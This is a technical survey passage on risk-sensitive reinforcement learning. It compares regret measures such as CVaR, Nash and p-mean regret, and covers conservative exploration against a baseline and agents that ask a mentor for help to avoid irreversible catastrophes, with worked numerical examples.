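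V⋆ − ( (1/K) × sum over k of V(π_k)^p )^(1/p).

With p = 1 this is average regret. As p approaches 0, the second term becomes the geometric mean of the values, and the measure is called Nash regret. As p falls towards −∞, only the worst episode counts.

| | A | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average regret | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Variance of regret | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Mean–variance, ρ = 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
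| Mean–variance, ρ = 10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Worst-episode regret | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Nash regret (p → 0) | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| p-mean regret, p = −1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| p-mean regret, p = −2 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.70 |

Mean–variance can penalise an improvement, which is a serious defect. For any ρ above 2.5, it ranks D ahead of E, even though E does at least as well as D in every episode and better in 20 of them. CVaR, worst-episode regret and p-mean regret never penalise an improvement in this way.

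These three measures still require a judgement about how much the bad episodes matter. F has a lower CVaR than D when the worst 20% of episodes count, but a higher one when only the worst 10% do. Changing p from −1 to −2 also reverses their order under p-mean regret. P-mean regret also depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. Adding 1 to every reward leaves all the Δ_k unchanged, yet F's p-mean regret at p = −1 falls from 0.47 to 0.15. The measure therefore makes sense only if a reward of zero has a real meaning, such as no benefit.

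None of the four measures depends on the order of the episodes, so B and C score the same on all of them. Detecting late failures requires a bound that falls over time, such as the uniform last-iterate (ULI) guarantee.

### Learning with CVaR as the goal

CVaR can also replace expected reward as the agent's objective, which deals directly with the policy that costs 100 once in a hundred episodes. Over the worst 1% of episodes, that policy has an average cost of 100, compared with 1 for the steady policy. For an episode's total reward G, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the bad outcomes are the low ones, so

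CVaR(π) = the highest value, over all targets b, of b − E[(b − G)₊]/τ.

CVaR regret adds up the gaps between the best achievable CVaR and the CVaR of the policy in each episode.

*Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (Wang, Kallus and Sun, 2023) introduced a variant of UCB-VI for this objective. Before each episode, the agent chooses a target b, then tries to fall short of it by as little as possible on average. The best action depends on how much of the target is still missing, so the agent treats that amount as part of the state.

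Wang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can have a CVaR regret below order √(SAK/τ) in the worst case. They also proved that their algorithm achieves this rate if total rewards have a suitably smooth distribution, which excludes tasks that end in plain success or failure. For other tasks, they proved only a weaker bound of order √(SAK)/τ. *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI* (Yuanlong Chen, 2026) proves that the same algorithm achieves the √(SAK/τ) rate without the smoothness assumption, up to logarithmic factors and terms that grow more slowly with K.

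A target of 0 cannot be missed, so its estimated CVaR is 0. The agent picks the target b with the highest estimated CVaR, which must therefore be at least 0. The estimated expected shortfall is then at most τb, and so at most τ. Because the shortfall lies between 0 and 1, its variance is no greater than its mean, and is therefore at most τ plus an estimation error, whereas the earlier proof used a bound of 1. The total error in the estimated shortfalls is then of order √(τSAK), and dividing by τ gives √(SAK/τ).

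With 10 states, 4 actions, a million episodes and τ = 0.05, this is about 28,000, compared with 126,000 for the older general bound. The corresponding rate for an agent that maximises expected reward is 6,300. The rate is higher for an agent that focuses on the worst 5% of outcomes because only a small share of episodes provides information about them.

The full bound has two more terms:

√(SAK/τ) + (SAHK^(1/4) + S²AH)/τ.

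If episodes have ten steps, the additional terms in the example total about 333,000, far more than the leading term. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the leading term becomes the largest only after about 6.4 billion episodes. The proof also assumes that the agent knows the reward distributions. Low CVaR regret doesn't make the learning phase safe, because the agent must still discover which policies have bad worst cases and may play some of them while learning this.

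### CVaR of cumulative regret

CVaR can also be applied to whole training runs. *Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes* (Bongole, Zamani and colleagues, 2026) studies the average cumulative regret in the worst fraction τ of runs, where both the problem and the agent's experience are random. With τ = 0.1, this average is 9.9 for the crude bandit learner, compared with an expected regret of 4.51.

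The upper bound on average regret over the worst share τ of runs is derived from a high-probability bound for UCB-VI. The conversion is the same as for expected regret, except that δ is τ/(KH) instead of 1/(KH), because a failure weighs 1/τ times as much in this average. For problems with the same transitions at every step, the result is of order H√(SAK) × log(1/τ), leaving out other logarithms and smaller terms. A lower bound for problems with three states has the same dependence on H, A and K but contains √log(1/τ) instead of log(1/τ). The upper bound therefore grows only slowly as τ shrinks. However, its constants are so large that in the problem with 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, with τ = 0.01, it exceeds the maximum possible regret until about episode 46 billion.

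### Fairness across rounds

Krishna and colleagues motivate p-mean regret with the example of a public programme that installs solar panels, one household per round. Average regret could be low even if the first households got poor installations. Simple regret would not count those households.

Their algorithm picks arms at random for a while and then runs UCB. The random phase guarantees every household a reasonable expected reward, because with N arms the best one has a 1/N chance of being picked. Plain UCB lacks this protection, and Krishna and colleagues cite an example in which its Nash regret is almost 1, the maximum. A single round with an expected reward extremely close to zero can pull down the geometric mean.

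Ignoring logarithmic factors, the algorithm's p-mean regret after T rounds is of order √(N/T) for p between 0 and 1, including the Nash case. For p below −1, it falls more slowly, as √N × T^(−1/(4|p|)), so halving the regret at p = −2 takes 256 times as many rounds.

These results assume that every arm's mean reward is above a threshold that shrinks as T grows. With Krishna and colleagues' constants, and if the logarithms are natural, the threshold for two arms is above 1 until T reaches about 3 × 10^19, so no bandit with rewards between 0 and 1 meets the assumption before then, although they call it mild. *Revisiting Social Welfare in Bandits* (2025) obtains nearly optimal bounds without such an assumption, by using the data to decide how long the initial exploration lasts.

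The bandit version of Nash regret uses each round's expected reward, averaged over runs, so it does not measure differences between runs. The crude learner's expected reward is 0.555 in nearly every round, so its Nash regret is about 0.045, even though 45% of its runs settle on the worse arm.

For sufficiently negative p, no algorithm can make p-mean regret vanish, even with two arms. Worst-episode regret is the simplest case. Suppose one arm has a mean of 0.9 and the other 0.1, and the agent doesn't know which is which. Whatever it does in round 1, its expected regret in that round is at least 0.4 for one of the two arrangements, and later learning can't reduce it. To avoid bad early episodes, an agent needs some knowledge before it starts.

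### Staying close to a trusted baseline

Often the agent can start from an existing policy that works acceptably. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, consider a company that wants to test new web pages but cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its current revenue at any time. The existing page is a default arm with mean reward μ₀. The agent must satisfy

total mean reward of the arms pulled up to round t ≥ (1 − a)μ₀t, for every t,

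where a is the tolerated loss, 0.1 in the example. This is called conservative exploration. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2023) contrasts it with a constrained MDP, which restricts the policy the agent should end up with. Conservative exploration restricts the learning process.

The difference between the two sides of the inequality is the agent's budget. In each round, Wu and colleagues' algorithm does the following:

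1. It finds the arm that UCB would pull.
2. It calculates a cautious estimate of what the budget would be after that pull.
3. It pulls the arm if the estimate is at least zero, and otherwise pulls the default arm.

Suppose μ₀ is 0.5. Each default pull adds 0.05 to the budget. An untried arm may give no reward, which would use up 0.45, so the agent pulls the default arm nine times before its first experiment. Once it has enough data to be confident that a new arm's mean is at least 0.45, pulling that arm no longer uses up any budget.

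With N alternative arms and T rounds, regret is at most of order

√(NT) + N/(aμ₀),

leaving out logarithms. For four alternatives and 10,000 rounds this is 200 + 80. The simpler strategy of building up the whole budget first can multiply the 200 by 1/(aμ₀), or 20. Wu and colleagues also prove a lower bound, which shows that the extra N/(aμ₀) is unavoidable in the worst case. In simulations with a default mean of 0.5 and a best mean of 0.6, their algorithm eventually did nearly as well as ordinary UCB. When an opponent chooses the rewards, their bound on the extra regret rises to order N/(aμ₀)², and they leave open whether this is necessary.

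Unlike a penalty on variance, the constraint doesn't discourage improvement. But it applies to a running total, so good rounds can offset bad ones, as they do with weak violation. After 900 default pulls, the agent in the example could pull an arm that gives no reward 100 times in a row.

### Conservative exploration in MDPs

Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, extend the idea to MDPs. For episodic tasks, their condition is

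V(π_1) + … + V(π_k) ≥ (1 − a) × k × V(π_b), for every k,

where π_b is the baseline policy. They considered using actual rewards instead of values but rejected this, because even an optimal policy could break the condition through bad luck. Allowing for luck would require a margin that grows like the square root of time. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) does constrain the rewards actually received, but it assumes a default arm that always pays the same known amount.

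The agent computes an optimistic policy, then calculates pessimistic values for that policy and the earlier ones. It plays the baseline whenever these values would not satisfy the condition. The number of baseline episodes grows only logarithmically, so the agent keeps the √K regret rate of UCB-VI, but the factor multiplying the logarithm can be enormous. With 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps, a = 0.1, rewards of at least 0.5 per step and a baseline that is 1 below the optimum, the bound allows about 760 million baseline episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

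Without resets, returning to the baseline may not rebuild the budget at once, because exploration may have left the agent in a worse state than the baseline would have reached. Garcelon and colleagues therefore assume that every policy eventually visits every state. The bound on the number of baseline steps then grows like √T. In results averaged over 100 runs of a 70,000-step inventory problem, their algorithm always met the condition, while ordinary UCRL2 often broke it early.

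In *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2023) constrain each episode separately, so earlier good episodes cannot offset later bad ones. With probability at least 1 − δ, their algorithm StepMix keeps V(π_k) at or above a threshold in every episode. It constructs policies between the baseline and the optimistic policy, and mixes them so that even a pessimistic estimate of the value meets the threshold.

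If the baseline's value is κ above the threshold and Δ_b below the optimum, regret is at most of order

√(H³SAK) + H³SAΔ_b/κ²,

leaving out logarithms. The first term is the best possible rate without any constraint. A known lower bound for the weaker, cumulative condition has H³SAΔ_b/(κ(κ + Δ_b)) as its second term. In the small problem with κ = 1 and Δ_b = 3, these second terms are 120,000 and 30,000, so protecting every episode multiplies the additional regret by at most four, apart from constants and logarithms. OptPess-LP, which handles general safety costs, instead has a bound in which 1/κ multiplies the part that grows with √K.

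Li and colleagues give the example of a robot that must not damage itself while learning to walk. StepMix doesn't quite ensure this, because its threshold applies to expected reward, and an unlucky episode can still end in a fall. Li and colleagues also show that the agent can learn a baseline from recorded data if there is enough of it. Newer work uses similarly strict conditions. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026), for example, requires the expected reward in every round to be at least a fixed fraction of the baseline's.

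### When a mistake cannot be undone

Resets limit the damage of any mistake to one episode, so its regret is at most H. Without resets, some mistakes have no such limit. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which an agent has two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing indicates which is which.

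If the rewards are 1 and 0 per step, the agent's expected regret over T steps is at least T/2 for one of the two arrangements, so no algorithm can guarantee an average expected regret below 1/2 per step, however large T is. After the wrong choice, the agent receives 0 at every step, so the variance of its reward over those steps is zero.

Ordinary regret guarantees rely on assumptions that rule out the problem. UCB-VI assumes that the environment resets after each episode, and UCRL2 assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. Some papers instead compare the agent with the best behaviour from its current state onwards. An agent in Hell does perfectly by that standard, since no action there is better than another.

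Sublinear regret is also too weak a goal when every step carries a risk of catastrophe. Suppose that a safe policy exists and that regret at each step is the probability of a fatal error. If cumulative regret is √T, it reaches 100 over 10,000 steps, an average risk of 1% per step. If the risk is the same at every step, the chance of surviving all 10,000 is 0.99^10,000, or about 10^(−44). Even a Nash regret of 0.001 would give only a 1 in 22,000 chance of survival.

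### Asking a mentor for help

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) therefore uses the product of the survival probabilities at each step, which is the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. At each step, the agent can ask what a mentor would do, and it then takes that action. The mentor might be a doctor supervising an AI system or a backup driver in an automated car. Regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. The agent gets no other feedback, because nobody observes the true probability of a catastrophe.

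As the time horizon T grows, the agent's total regret and the share of steps on which it asks for help should both approach zero.

A mentor alone is not enough, because the agent must decide when to ask. The main assumption, local generalization, is that taking the mentor's action for situation x′ in situation x changes the survival probability by at most L times the distance between x and x′, where L is a constant.

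Even with this assumption, Plaut and colleagues prove that any agent that asks on a vanishing share of steps can have a regret close to 1. Their proof divides the situations into many sections, each with its own safe action, so that advice about one section doesn't help in another. Suppose L = 1 and there are a million steps and 10,000 sections. Each wrong action adds an average risk of 1 in 40,000. An agent that has asked about few of the sections must guess in the rest, and about half its guesses are wrong. Its chance of surviving all million steps is about 4 in a million, while the mentor would certainly survive.

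The mentor's policy must therefore also belong to a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues measure the complexity of the class by its VC dimension, the largest number of situations to which its policies can assign two actions in every possible combination. A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations are sufficiently random. If an opponent can choose them freely, the class needs a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure for situations that arrive in sequence.

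The algorithm learns to predict the mentor's actions with a standard online method called Hedge, which limits the number of wrong actions. Before taking an action, it asks for help if the current situation is far from every earlier one in which the mentor recommended that action. By local generalization, this limits the risk of each wrong action.

If n numbers describe a situation, then, leaving out logarithms and other constants, regret is at most of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of requests is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). For a million steps:

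| Numbers describing a situation | Bound on regret | Share of steps with a request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10% |
| 10 | 0.52 | 72% |

The guarantee is therefore very weak for realistic descriptions such as camera images. It is also relative to the mentor's record, so it is little help if the mentor is likely to cause a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications where no mentor is nearly always safe.

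An agent could also often avoid catastrophe by doing nothing useful, so staying safe doesn't mean it does the task well. The 2025 paper extends the results to reward in MDPs with irreversible actions, infinitely many states and no resets. It compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting state, so an agent that enters Hell gets no credit for behaving well there.

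The proof relies on the agent never observing survival probabilities. Its behaviour therefore can't depend on them, so the safety guarantee holds for every admissible choice of these probabilities. Plaut and colleagues choose them to represent transition probabilities. The guarantee then implies that the agent reaches nearly the same states as the mentor, and so earns nearly the same reward. Both regret and the number of requests grow at most like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), again leaving out logarithms and constants. With n = 10 and a million steps, the agent may ask on about half of them.

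In practice, safety depends heavily on whether the agent can recognise an unfamiliar situation. Plaut and colleagues give the example of 3 mm and 3.1 mm spots on an X-ray, which would normally carry a similar cancer risk. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, an agent that judged similarity by size alone could treat the larger spot as familiar and never ask for help.
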